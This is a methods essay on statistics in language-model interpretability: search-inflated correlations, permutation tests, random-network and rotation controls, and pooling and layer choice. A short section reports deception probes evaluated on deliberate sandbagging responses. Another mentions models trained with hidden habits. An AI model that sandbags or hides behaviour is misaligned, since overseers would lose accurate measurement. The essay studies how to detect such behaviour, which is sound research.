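Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples and strict significance thresholds more than circular analysis. He simulated studies of 20 people that tested 10 brain regions chosen in advance, with a true correlation of 0.40 and a threshold of p < 0.005 for each region. Only 13% of the tests were significant, and those correlations averaged 0.69. This inflation came from the filter described in the previous section, applied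 at a stricter threshold, since the simulations involved no circular selection of voxels.

Yarkoni's argument implies that correcting the p-value for the search doesn't fix the inflated correlation. With 12 models and 96 independent recipes, a coefficient must reach about 0.85 to pass the corrected threshold, up from 0.58 without the correction, so the estimates that pass are even higher. A corrected p-value can support the modest claim that some recipe in the grid correlates with refusal. To claim that the predictor explains 61% of the variance, the team needs an estimate from data it didn't use to choose the recipe.

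### The max-statistic permutation test

The team can measure the effect of the overlap between recipes directly by repeating its search on data in which any relationship is accidental. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used this logic to set a threshold for their simulated brain maps. They generated 1,000 maps without any effect and recorded the largest cluster of active voxels in each. For a grid of recipes, the max-statistic permutation test does the same with shuffled outcomes:

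1. Compute the predictor for each of the 12 models under each of the 96 recipes.
2. Correlate each recipe's 12 values with the 12 refusal scores, and record the largest absolute correlation. In the invented example, this is 0.78.
3. Shuffle the refusal scores across the models, so that each model receives a score at random. Use the same shuffle for all 96 recipes.
4. Recompute all 96 correlations and keep only the largest absolute value.
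5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example B = 9,999.
6. Count the shuffles whose largest value is at least 0.78, and compute p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

Using one shuffle for the whole grid in step 3 accounts for the overlap between recipes. The predictors don't change, so two recipes that agree closely in the real data also agree closely in every shuffle. If the team shuffled the scores separately for each recipe, it would treat the recipes as independent and get a p-value near 0.24 however much the recipes overlap.

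If 400 of the 9,999 shuffles reached 0.78, for example, the p-value would be 401/10,000, or 0.04. The team can also use the 95th percentile of the largest values, one from each shuffle, as a threshold for every recipe in the grid. The threshold would be about 0.85 for 96 independent recipes and about 0.77 for a grid that behaves like 15 independent recipes. If several recipes exceed it, the team can report all of them and still have at most a 5% chance of any false positive when none of the recipes is related to refusal.

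The test takes little compute because the team doesn't have to run the language models again. It computes the activations once, and 9,999 shuffles then require fewer than a million correlations across 12 numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of statistical practice in the field, uses the same formula for a different test and notes that it is valid for any number of draws. The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. More shuffles also make the p-value more stable. If the true p-value is 0.05, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.022 with 99 shuffles, 0.007 with 999 and 0.002 with 9,999. There are 479 million ways to arrange 12 scores, which is more than enough for 9,999 shuffles.

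The grid must contain everything the team tried. If the team also tried the other formulas, normalisations and probe sets, step 4 has to cover all 1,152 recipes. If it computed both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients and planned to report the higher one, it must also take the higher one for each shuffle. If it dropped an outlier whenever that improved the fit, it must apply the same rule to each shuffle. The test cannot correct for attempts that nobody recorded, and a grid drawn up afterwards around the team's favourite recipe will be too small.

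A significant result means that randomly pairing models with scores rarely produces a maximum correlation this high. Model size could still explain the correlation, since shuffling the scores breaks their link with size as well as with the predictor. The result also does not show that the winning recipe is better than the runner-up, because the test does not compare recipes with each other. The 0.78 is still the highest of 96 estimates, so the single-recipe interval of 0.37 to 0.94 does not apply to it.

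A non-significant result is weak evidence against a relationship. If one recipe had a true correlation of 0.78, it would pass the threshold for a single test in about 90% of panels of 12 models, but the threshold corrected for 96 independent recipes in fewer than 30%. The team can therefore gain statistical power if, before running the test, it drops recipes it has no reason to believe in, such as those that read the first two layers.

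### Shuffling when models come in families

The shuffles above treat the 12 models as interchangeable. If models in the same family resemble each other, as the previous section assumed, shuffling freely breaks up groups of similar scores that stay together in the real data. Treating related observations as independent is an error called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

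For a single recipe, freely shuffling 12 scores gives correlations with a standard deviation of 0.30. But if both the predictor and refusal have a within-family correlation of 0.7, chance correlations between unrelated variables have a standard deviation of about 0.41. The test therefore compares the real correlation with chance correlations that are too small, so its p-value is too low.

One remedy is to shuffle scores only within each family, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements for 4 families of 3 models. Every arrangement preserves the differences between families, so if those differences produce the correlation of 0.78, the shuffled correlations will be high too and the result will not be significant. These shuffles suit the earlier check that controls for family, and they work best after the team has subtracted the family averages. Shuffling within families cannot provide evidence that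 the predictor explains why one developer's models refuse more than another's.

To test the overall correlation, the team can swap whole families' scores as blocks and also shuffle the scores within each block. With four families of three models, this gives 24 × 1,296 = 31,104 arrangements. This is valid only if the families are interchangeable and the models within each family are too. Families must also be the same size to swap scores, so in a panel with families of 6, 3, 2 and 1, the team can only shuffle within families.

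Far fewer than 31,104 of the arrangements may be meaningfully different. If models within each family were nearly identical, shuffling inside a block would change almost nothing, leaving in effect only the 24 ways of ordering 4 families. The lowest possible p-value would then be about 1/24, or 0.04, and the test would reach it only if the observed arrangement ranked first.

### Choosing the recipe on separate data

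Instead of correcting for a search, a team can choose the recipe without using the data that will test it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues require the reported statistic to be independent of the selection criterion when there is no real effect. The table shows what the invented team gives up under several ways of meeting this requirement, with the full search for comparison. It assumes that the models are independent.

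| How the team chooses the recipe | Models left for the test | Smallest coefficient with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches all 96 recipes, then corrects | 12 | between 0.58 and 0.85, depending on overlap |
| Uses a criterion that does not involve behaviour | 12 | 0.58 |
| Uses another behaviour in the same models | 12 | 0.58 if the two behaviours are unrelated |
| Uses earlier models | 12 | 0.58 |
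| Uses half of the panel | 6 | 0.81 |

The easiest option is to choose the recipe using the models' internals alone. This resembles the first remedy Vul and colleagues proposed, which was to select voxels without using the behavioural scores and only then compute the correlation. The invented team could choose the layer and token rule at which its probe best separates harmful from harmless requests, averaged over the 12 models, without looking at any refusal rates. It would then need no correction, however many recipes it compared. But the recipe that detects harmful requests best may not be the one that predicts refusal best. Sadeghi and Becker found that detection and steering favour different directions, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

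Choosing the recipe on another behaviour, such as flattery, also keeps all 12 models for the test. But if the two behaviours correlate across models, some of the luck in the first search carries over to the second test. Suppose no recipe has a real relationship with either behaviour, and the best of 96 independent recipes correlates with flattery at 0.73 by chance. If flattery and refusal correlate at 0.6 in these models, that recipe will correlate with refusal at 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.44 on average. The team should report how the two behaviours correlate and prefer a behaviour nearly unrelated to refusal. The two behaviours may also depend on different layers, and the team may then choose a recipe that misses a real relationship.

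Choosing the recipe on earlier models avoids this overlap if those models are separate from the panel. The team would need to measure their activations and refusal rates. A layer that worked in older models may also be the wrong one in newer models, even at the same relative depth. If the new models are updates of the old ones, a chance feature of one developer's training can appear in both groups, so it is best to select the recipe on some model families and test it on others.

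Splitting the panel in half has the biggest drawbacks. With 6 models for the test, a true correlation of 0.78 would reach significance only about half the time. The recipe also has to be chosen from 96 candidates using only the other 6 models, so the one that scores highest may do so mostly by luck.

Nested leave-one-model-out selection makes fuller use of a small panel. The team sets one model aside, searches all 96 recipes on the other 11, and fits a line from the winning predictor to refusal in those 11. It then uses the line to forecast refusal in the model it set aside. Repeating this for each model gives 12 forecasts, each made without the outcome it predicts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that researchers must repeat the selection in every round. If the team picks the recipe on all 12 models and cross-validates only the line, it has already used each held-out model's outcome to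 choose the recipe.

It may seem natural to correlate the 12 forecasts with the 12 outcomes, but this is misleading. Suppose the predictor is useless and the fitted line is flat. The forecast for each model is then the average of the other 11, which is slightly lower for models that refuse more. The forecasts correlate with the outcomes at exactly −1. A better measure compares the squared errors of the forecasts with those of that simple average:

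Q² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ₋ᵢ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the forecast for model i and ȳ₋ᵢ is the average outcome of the other 11 models. A value of 0 means the forecasts were no better than guessing that average, and a negative value means they were worse. To get a p-value, the team shuffles the outcomes and repeats the whole procedure, including the 12 searches.

With 12 models, Q² is very imprecise, and one badly predicted model can turn it negative. Different recipes may also win in different rounds. Q² then measures how well searching this grid works and is not evidence for any particular recipe. When the team holds out one model, the other two models in its family stay among the 11 and can make the forecast look better than it would be for a model from a new developer. Holding out a whole family prevents this, but leaves only 9 models for each search and only 4 rounds.

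The invented team could keep all 12 models and split the prompts instead, choosing the recipe on one half and testing it on the other. The reply by Vul and colleagues describes a similar reanalysis in brain imaging, in which Poldrack and Mumford chose voxels on some scanning runs and tested them on others. The correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, which halves the variance explained. But both parts of the data came from the same people, and Vul and colleagues acknowledged that researchers might need to separate people too. For the invented team, using the same models in both halves is the larger concern. With 1,000 prompts per model, the two halves would give nearly the same scores, so a recipe that gives the strongest correlation because of which 12 models the team happened to study would do so in both halves.

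A replication has to use the first team's recipe, because a second study that runs its own search does not settle whether the correlation is real. Vul and colleagues make the same point about brain regions, arguing that one circular analysis cannot validate another. If a second team searches 96 recipes and finds its best correlation at a different layer, it has shown again that searching many recipes produces a high maximum correlation.

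### Random networks as a control

Besides shuffling outcomes, interpretability researchers can compare a trained network with one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some voxels appeared to respond because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests.

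The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early transformer language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. It averages the activations over the tokens of each of 300 sentences from film reviews, and extracts the principal components of those averages at each layer. It then correlates every component with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of these correlations are significant at p < 0.05, which with 300 sentences requires a coefficient of only about 0.11. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests, and says the correlations would probably not survive it.

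In the second half of the experiment, the researchers trained a probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance. The effect is real, because a random network still gives different words different vectors. Averaging those vectors over a sentence retains information about which words the sentence contains, and words such as "awful" indicate sentiment. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

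To separate the two explanations, the paper's Appendix A applies the same analysis to the trained network and to B randomly initialised copies. The p-value uses the formula from step 6, counting the copies that do at least as well as the trained network. With 100 copies of BERT and 1,000 review sentences, the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it was not significantly better than the random copies at any layer. The gap between the trained network and the copies grew in the later layers, so training may still have contributed something.

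Other tasks gave different results. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of trained BERT did significantly better than the random copies. The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained token embeddings, which are the vectors fed into the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% by the end of the random network but rose slightly in the trained one. The difference between the two networks was clearly significant by the final layers.

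These experiments study information inside one network, and each observation is a sentence, a word or a place. A correlation across 12 models needs a different version of the control. The invented team would reinitialise each of the 12 models with random weights, keeping its architecture and tokenizer, and compute the predictor with the same recipe. It would then correlate the 12 resulting values with the trained models' refusal rates, because a random network produces gibberish and has no meaningful refusal rate. Repeating this with new random weights gives a distribution of correlations for predictors computed from untrained networks.

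That distribution may not be centred on zero. Model size could again be a shared cause, because larger models have more dimensions, which can make it easier for a probe to separate two sets of prompts even when the weights are random. If the random networks produced correlations around 0.6, much of the observed 0.78 could come from architecture alone. The team could then take each model's predictor value with trained weights, subtract its average value with random weights, and test whether the difference still correlates with refusal.

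The team needs the shuffled outcomes to assess luck in the choice of models, and the random networks to assess whether training matters. Suppose the random-network correlations all lie between 0.05 and 0.15. The trained value of 0.78 is far outside that range, so the p-value will be as low as the number of copies allows. But the same would happen if the trained predictors were unrelated to refusal and lined up with it by chance in these 12 models. Every random copy uses the same 12 architectures and outcomes, so the control cannot measure how much the correlation would vary with other models. If the team searched 96 recipes, it has to take the highest correlation from the whole grid in both tests.

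A third procedure, easily confused with shuffling outcomes, is to shuffle the labels in the probe set. The team would randomly relabel the requests as harmful or harmless, refit the probe in each model and recompute the correlation. If the correlation stayed high, the predictor would not depend on harmfulness and might reflect some general property such as the size of the activations.

### Why rotating activations often tests nothing

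*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible control and notes that they take little compute. A rotation multiplies every activation h by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. This changes the coordinates while preserving all lengths and angles.

For most linear probes, the predictor does not change either. Suppose the team rotates the activations and then refits its probe as a difference in means. Both class averages rotate along with the data, so the new direction is Qw, and the new score is

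(Qw)·(Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = w·h

In the earlier example, w = (0.6, 0.8) gives h = (3, 1) a score of 2.6. After a rotation by 90 degrees, w becomes (−0.8, 0.6) and h becomes (−1, 3), and the score is 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 again. Rotation also leaves the score unchanged for the Fisher discriminant, cosine similarity and logistic regression with the usual penalty on the squared length of w. So every rotated version of the invented predictor would correlate with refusal at exactly 0.78, and the formula would return p = 1 however strong the evidence was.

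Rotating the activations is informative only for measures that depend on the coordinate system, such as the activation of a single neuron, the number of dimensions close to zero, or a probe with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights. Max pooling also depends on the coordinate system, because it takes the maximum of each dimension separately. For example, two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (1, 2) pool to (3, 2), which a 90-degree rotation turns into (−2, 3), but rotating the tokens before pooling gives (−1, 3). If a result from such a measure disappears after rotation, it depended on the axes in which the network stores its activations.

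The outcome also changes if the team rotates the activations but keeps the original probe. The score is then w·(Qh) = (Qᵀw)·h, which amounts to scoring the original activations along a random direction. This is a reasonable test of whether the probe's direction predicts refusal better than an arbitrary one. A team that reports a rotation control therefore has to state whether it refitted the probe, because the test is uninformative if it did.

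## Studies that change the token position or the layer

The most direct way to test whether a result depends on the extraction point is to move that point and keep everything else fixed. Several studies from 2026 did this, but few compared correlations across models. Most analyze sentences, responses, features or layers, and use six or fewer models. They can show that moving the extraction point changes a result within a model, which makes a similar change plausible in a panel of 12 models, but they do not measure that change.

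### Where the noun falls in the prompt

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, studied how language models represent concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can see or touch. They took 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, each containing a target noun, and asked four models to rate the noun's concreteness from 1 to 5. For their main analysis, they trained a small neural network to predict people's ratings of the noun from the model's activation at the last prompt token, and ignored the model's written answer.

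When the noun was the last word of the prompt, the predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.98. When several words followed it, the correlation fell to 0.80, give or take 0.10. Ghosh and Jiang attribute the drop to the weight these models give to recent tokens. They ran their experiments with the prompt that gave the highest correlation, and do not say how many prompts they tried.

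With 25,000 sentences, the standard error of a correlation near 0.80 is about 0.002 if the sentences are independent, so sampling error can hardly explain the gap between 0.80 and 0.98. But 0.98 is the result for the most favourable prompt, and a researcher who words the question differently will probably get a correlation closer to 0.80.

The noun's position may also not explain the whole drop. The correlation was 0.98 in all four models when the prompt contained only the noun, without its sentence. With the sentence included and the noun still last, it was between 0.82 and 0.92. If the prompts that scored 0.80 included the sentence and those that scored 0.98 did not, the sentence could account for more than half of the drop. The network could also partly memorise ratings, because the 25,000 sentences contain only 15,853 different nouns and a noun has the same human rating in every sentence.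 This could happen unless all the sentences with a given noun were on the same side of the split between training and test data. Memorising would help most when the prompt omits the sentence, since two prompts about the same noun are then identical.

Choosing the prompt with the highest correlation is also questionable for this study. Ghosh and Jiang want to know how context changes a noun's meaning, as in "window of opportunity", but the human ratings are for words in isolation. Selecting the best match to those ratings favours a measurement that reflects the noun alone.

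### Averaging the response or reading its end

In September 2026, a researcher tested how pooling affects probes for deception. One probe used activations averaged over the whole response, and another used the average over its last four tokens. All the activations came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 27.5% of its depth. The researcher trained the probes on 287 honest and deceptive role-playing responses, then tested them on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some honest and some from sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Performance was measured by AUROC, here the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one.

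The researcher then replaced every response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer and scored the responses again with the same probes.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

On the original responses, the probe that averaged all tokens usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive, while the probe for the last four tokens did slightly better than chance. The same edit to the text raised one probe's AUROC and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The researcher had chosen the four-token window on another Llama model and fixed the comparison in writing before analysing this one, so a search over windows did not inflate the difference. The difference was still 0.395 after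 a later correction to how the code assembled the training responses.

The researcher concluded that a report on such a probe has to state which tokens it averaged in training and testing, but did not claim that formatting alone explained the reversed ranking. That caution is appropriate because the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had earned a response its "deceptive" label, so the probes may have had little deception left to detect. The interval reflects uncertainty about the responses but not about the model, the fixed sentence or the training of the probes. In an earlier test on Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence barely changed the AUROC for the whole response. The experiment is strong evidence that pooling can reverse the effect of an edit in one model, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

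### Why the last generated token can be a poor choice

The deception probes used activations from text that the model had not written. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) examined activations from text that a model generated itself. They gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, and they compared its final-layer activations with a vision model's representations of the images.

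Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), works on pairs of examples. It builds one table, K, of how similar every two captions are in the language model, and another, L, of how similar the matching images are in the vision model. After centring both tables, it computes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is much like a correlation between the two tables. A value of 1 means the language model arranges the captions exactly as the vision model arranges the images, up to an overall scale.

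A simple average of the generated tokens had an alignment of 0.411, compared with 0.351 for max pooling, 0.293 for an attention-weighted average, and 0.291 for the best single token. Wang and colleagues picked that token for its alignment with the images, which gave single tokens an advantage, but it still scored lower than the simple average. Results barely varied across five random seeds. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of captions and images, the benefit of averaging disappeared, so averaging does not raise the score automatically. They concluded that the generated tokens carry complementary parts of the meaning.

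Averaging over prompt tokens did not bring the same improvement. The average reached only 0.184, about the same as the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt. Early prompt tokens cannot depend on later ones, so including them in the average can dilute the information.

In one test, the choice between the last token and the average of the tokens mattered more when the model generated text than when it only read the caption. Wang and colleagues checked whether each caption's nearest neighbour in the language model was also its nearest neighbour in the vision model. With generated text, this was true for 5.2% of captions using the average of the generated tokens and 0.8% using the last one. When the model only read the caption, it was true for 2.7% using the average and 2.2% using the last token.

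The length limit probably explains part of this contrast. The last token of a caption comes after all of the caption's content, but the last generated token is the 128th, wherever that falls in the response. One published sample stops at the word "Now" at the start of a new paragraph. A team that reads the last response token should therefore check whether the responses ended naturally.

The source of the response also matters. When Qwen3 read text by another model, OLMo3, alignment first rose and then fell as the average included more tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later text contained claims that conflicted with information Qwen3 had learned, such as placing a Dublin power station in Ontario. The invented team's response average could also change if the team gave all 12 models the same responses instead of having each model write its own.

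These results don't establish which pooling rule best predicts behaviour. Representations of the whole scene align better with images. But if a model's refusal is determined before it writes its first word, the last prompt token may represent that decision more clearly than an average over the response.

### When pooling changes the order of the models

Changing the pooling rule does not affect Pearson's or Spearman's correlation across models if it adds the same amount to every model's predictor or multiplies every predictor by the same positive number. The correlation can change only if some models' predictors shift more than others.

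As a small example, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used CKA to compare how models arrange colour descriptions, such as "dark green", with how similar the colours look to people. It measured that similarity in CIE–LAB, a coordinate system designed so that distances roughly match visible differences. The table gives the highest alignment at any layer for up to 1,000 English descriptions.

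| Model | Mean pooling | Max pooling | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.030 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.215 | 0.201 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.211 | 0.195 | 0.237 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.152 | 0.234 |

Switching from mean to last-token pooling cut Mistral's alignment by more than 80% and raised Qwen's by 20%. Mistral fell from first to fourth among the five models, and Qwen rose from last to second. The rank correlation between mean and max pooling is 0.70, and between mean and last-token pooling it is −0.20. The −0.20 is the counterpart of the 0.50 correlation between the invented team's two predictors. With only five models, both rank correlations are too imprecise to generalise from, but the changes within Gemma and Mistral are large.

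Loyola and colleagues concluded that last-token pooling is unstable and recommended average or max pooling instead. The agreement between those two methods is weaker support than it may seem, because both combine information from every token and may share the same errors. Showing which ranking of the models is more useful would require an outcome measured separately from the activations.

### Moving the layer within one model

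Researchers often steer a model by adding a direction v to its activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict how much strength a direction needs. Their directions came from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. They measured the smallest α, on a fixed grid up to 20, that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. They computed it from the autoencoder's weights, so it involves no choice of token.

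Each data point is a feature. Features in crowded regions should need less steering strength, because pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, so the expected correlation between crowding and strength is negative. Some features did not reach the threshold at any strength tested. Khan and colleagues report rank correlations both without these features and with them tied as the hardest to steer.

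| Model and layer | Relative depth | Features that reached the threshold | Correlation without the rest | Correlation with all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | 54 of 100 | −0.125 | −0.149 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
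| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 |

The headline correlation of −0.546 is the strongest in the study and comes from the larger Gemma model. Over five layers of the smaller model, the correlation goes from −0.288 to −0.512 and then to a value indistinguishable from zero. Khan and colleagues conclude that geometry predicts steering best at shallow to middle depths and loses its predictive value near the output.

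That pattern depends heavily on which features are in the sample. With all 100 features at each layer, the three correlations in the smaller Gemma model are −0.206, −0.222 and −0.149, almost flat across layers. Dropping the features that never reached the threshold more than doubles the correlation at layer 22 and barely changes the one at layer 24. This exclusion selects on the outcome, because it removes the features that were hardest to steer. The correlations with all features are the safer summary because they rank those features last, which uses what the experiment established about them. Even with those features excluded, the change from −0.288 to −0.512 is within sampling error (p ≈ 0.11).

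The Llama results do not clearly show a decline with depth either, because the direction of the change depends on which of two similar predictors is used. The correlation with neighbour density is slightly stronger at the deeper layer, while the correlation with similarity to the single nearest neighbour weakens from −0.266 to −0.163.

Khan and colleagues steered at the same layer they took the predictor from, so changing the layer also changed the outcome. In the smaller Gemma model, activations were about 2.5 times longer at layer 24 than at layer 22, and they report that the fixed grid of steering strengths therefore applied about 2.5 times more force. The model's text broke down at many of these strengths, and the researchers flagged layer 24 as unreliable and left it out of their main conclusions. The correlation may be missing at that layer because the experiment failed to measure steering,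 rather than because the predictor stopped working.

They also tested co-activation, which measures how strongly a feature's activity correlates with that of the features most often active alongside it. In the larger Gemma model at layer 20, co-activation correlated with the required strength at 0.328 (p = 0.004, 75 features). But 59 of the 75 features never activated on the 99 prompts used to compute co-activation, so their value was automatically zero. Among the 16 that did activate, the correlation was not significant (p = 0.38).

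The original correlation therefore mostly compared features that were active on those prompts with features that were not, so it isn't evidence about degrees of co-activation. Co-activation could still be useful, because the sample is too small to rule that out. With 16 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant, and a p-value of 0.38 corresponds to a coefficient of roughly 0.24, positive or negative. The number of inactive features is surprising, because the researchers had selected features that were more active on the same pool of prompts than on neutral text. That selection step used the highest activation over all tokens in a prompt. If the co-activation step chose tokens differently, that could explain the zeros.

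### Reporting only the best layer

Khan and colleagues published results for every layer they tested, so readers can question their conclusion. Other studies report the maximum across layers. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have a known habit, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They then measured how well interpretability methods could reveal the habit. One method was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its main score is the higher of the results at two layers. For steering and the logit lens, which translates activations into words from the vocabulary, the main score is the highest of the results at three layers.

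Taking the maximum over only two or three layers inflates the scores slightly. If the errors are independent and the true scores equal, the highest score is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value with two layers and 0.85 with three. With a standard error of 5 percentage points, this adds about 3 or 4 points. The published error bars are for the highest-scoring layer and do not include the uncertainty about which layer that is.

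This bias is too small to explain the study's largest differences. For example, activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% in models trained on those models' outputs. However, the maximum doesn't show whether two models were compared at the same layer, and it can make two methods look more alike than they are. At the last layer, the logit lens is identical to the Jacobian lens, a variant that corrects for how representations change between layers. Szablewski and colleagues note that this explains some of the agreement between the two.

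### When each point is a layer

In the colour study, Loyola and colleagues also asked whether alignment with human colour vision makes a layer more useful. At several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they measured alignment and trained a linear probe to tell warm colours from cool ones. Alignment correlated with probe accuracy across the layers (r = 0.70, p = 0.035), and they concluded that it predicts how well a layer supports colour tasks.

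Each data point in the correlation is a layer, so the more than 21,000 descriptions do not add to the sample size. The paper does not state how many layers the correlation includes, but r = 0.70 and p = 0.035 imply about nine. With nine independent points, the 95% interval would run from 0.07 to 0.93.

Neighbouring layers are not independent, however. Each layer only adds to the activations of the one before it, so measures computed from these activations tend to change gradually with depth. Two smooth curves often rise and fall together by chance, just as two unrelated economic series can for years.

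The earlier formula for related models can be adapted to layers. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring layers is a on one measure and b on the other, and that both weaken geometrically with distance. Two layers that are k steps apart then contribute aᵏbᵏ to the variance of the correlation, and the effective sample size is approximately

n_eff ≈ n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

If the invented team plotted all 24 layers of one model, with a = b = 0.9, the effective sample size would be 24 × 0.19/1.81, or about 2.5. If the team plotted only every other layer, it would have 12 points and the correlation between neighbours would fall to 0.81, but the effective sample size would still be about 2.5. The extra 12 layers would make the plot look more convincing but add almost no evidence.

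Across the colour study, Loyola and colleagues computed 120 correlations between layer measures and task accuracy. Of these, 12.5% were significant, and the average absolute correlation was 0.38. By the same calculation, if all of them used nine independent layers and there were no real relationships, about 5% would be significant and the average would be 0.29. Both reported figures are higher, which seems to support the conclusion.

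Suppose that neighbouring tested layers correlate at only 0.45 on both measures, so that the nine layers are equivalent to about six independent ones. Unrelated measures would then have an average absolute correlation of about 0.38, and about 15% of the tests would pass the significance threshold for nine independent layers. These values are close to what the study found. Under the same assumption, the p-value for r = 0.70 rises from 0.035 to about 0.12. The true similarity between the tested layers is unknown, and Loyola and colleagues do not describe adjusting for it. Correcting for 120 tests would weaken the evidence further.

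A separate problem is that alignment and accuracy both tend to be highest in the early layers and decline afterwards, so anything else that declines with depth would also correlate with accuracy. The two peaks also do not match well, although Loyola and colleagues write that accuracy is highest exactly where alignment peaks. They give the best layers for telling warm from cool colours as 6 in Mistral, 4 in Llama and 2 in Qwen, but on the English part of the same dataset, their tables place the alignment peak at layer 0, the token embeddings, in all three models.

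Correlating layer-to-layer changes instead of levels would remove much of a shared trend. It would be better to compute one correlation within each of many models and treat each model as a single observation. Holmström and colleagues did something similar, computing a correlation across languages within each of 21 models. Even then, models from the same family would count for less than one observation each, and a common decline with depth could produce the same sign in every model.

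### Matching layers across models

Researchers studying a panel of 12 models need a rule for which layer to read in each one. Three common rules are to use the same layer number, the same relative depth, or each model's best layer. Khan and colleagues' results show how much the rule can matter, even when comparing two models.

| Matching rule | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Stronger correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
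| Same layer number | −0.288 (layer 20) | −0.546 (layer 20) | Larger model |
| Similar relative depth | −0.512 (layer 22) | −0.327 (layer 36) | Smaller model |
| Best layer tested | −0.512 (layer 22) | −0.546 (layer 20) | Nearly equal |

Khan and colleagues compare the models at the same layer number and suggest that larger models have more structured features. But layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. When both models are measured at about 85% depth, the smaller one has the more structured features. None of the three differences is significant, and the largest difference has a p-value of about 0.06, so the data do not support a claim about model size under any of the rules for choosing layers.

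Comparing models at the same layer number is the hardest rule to defend when the models have different depths. It makes sense when the models share an architecture and depth, such as versions of one model before and after further training.

Relative depth aligns the first and last layers of all models, but it assumes that the models go through the same stages at the same pace in between. This assumption can fail. For another measure in the colour study, Loyola and colleagues computed how similarly each of six models arranges the same colours when they are named in different languages. Gemma-2-9B ranks third at the embeddings (0.622) and third at the final layer (0.467), but last at half depth (0.127). Across the six models, the ranking at half depth has a rank correlation of 0.20 with the ranking at the embeddings and 0.54 with the ranking at the final layer. A team that measured only at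 50% depth would probably treat Gemma-2-9B as an unusual model, but it may be unusual only in the depth at which its similarity dips.

Using each model's best layer avoids that assumption, but the best layer can be hard to locate. In five random samples of 122 descriptions, alignment in Gemma-2-9B peaked at layer 4.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Alignment in Llama, Mistral and Qwen peaked at layer 0 in every sample. Readings from very different depths also may not measure the same property.

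A maximum over layers also tends to be higher in deeper models. If the readings were independent noise, the highest of 48 layers would be about 0.3 standard deviations above the highest of 24 on average. Readings from real layers are correlated, so the difference would be smaller. Deeper models are often larger, so if larger models also refuse more often, taking the maximum can itself create a correlation with refusal.

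The team must also define the "best" layer without looking at the outcomes. If it could pick any of 24 layers separately for each of 12 models, it would have 24¹² (about 4 × 10¹⁶) ways to build the predictor and could fit almost any set of refusal rates. Using the same layer number or relative depth for all 12 models leaves only 24 ways.

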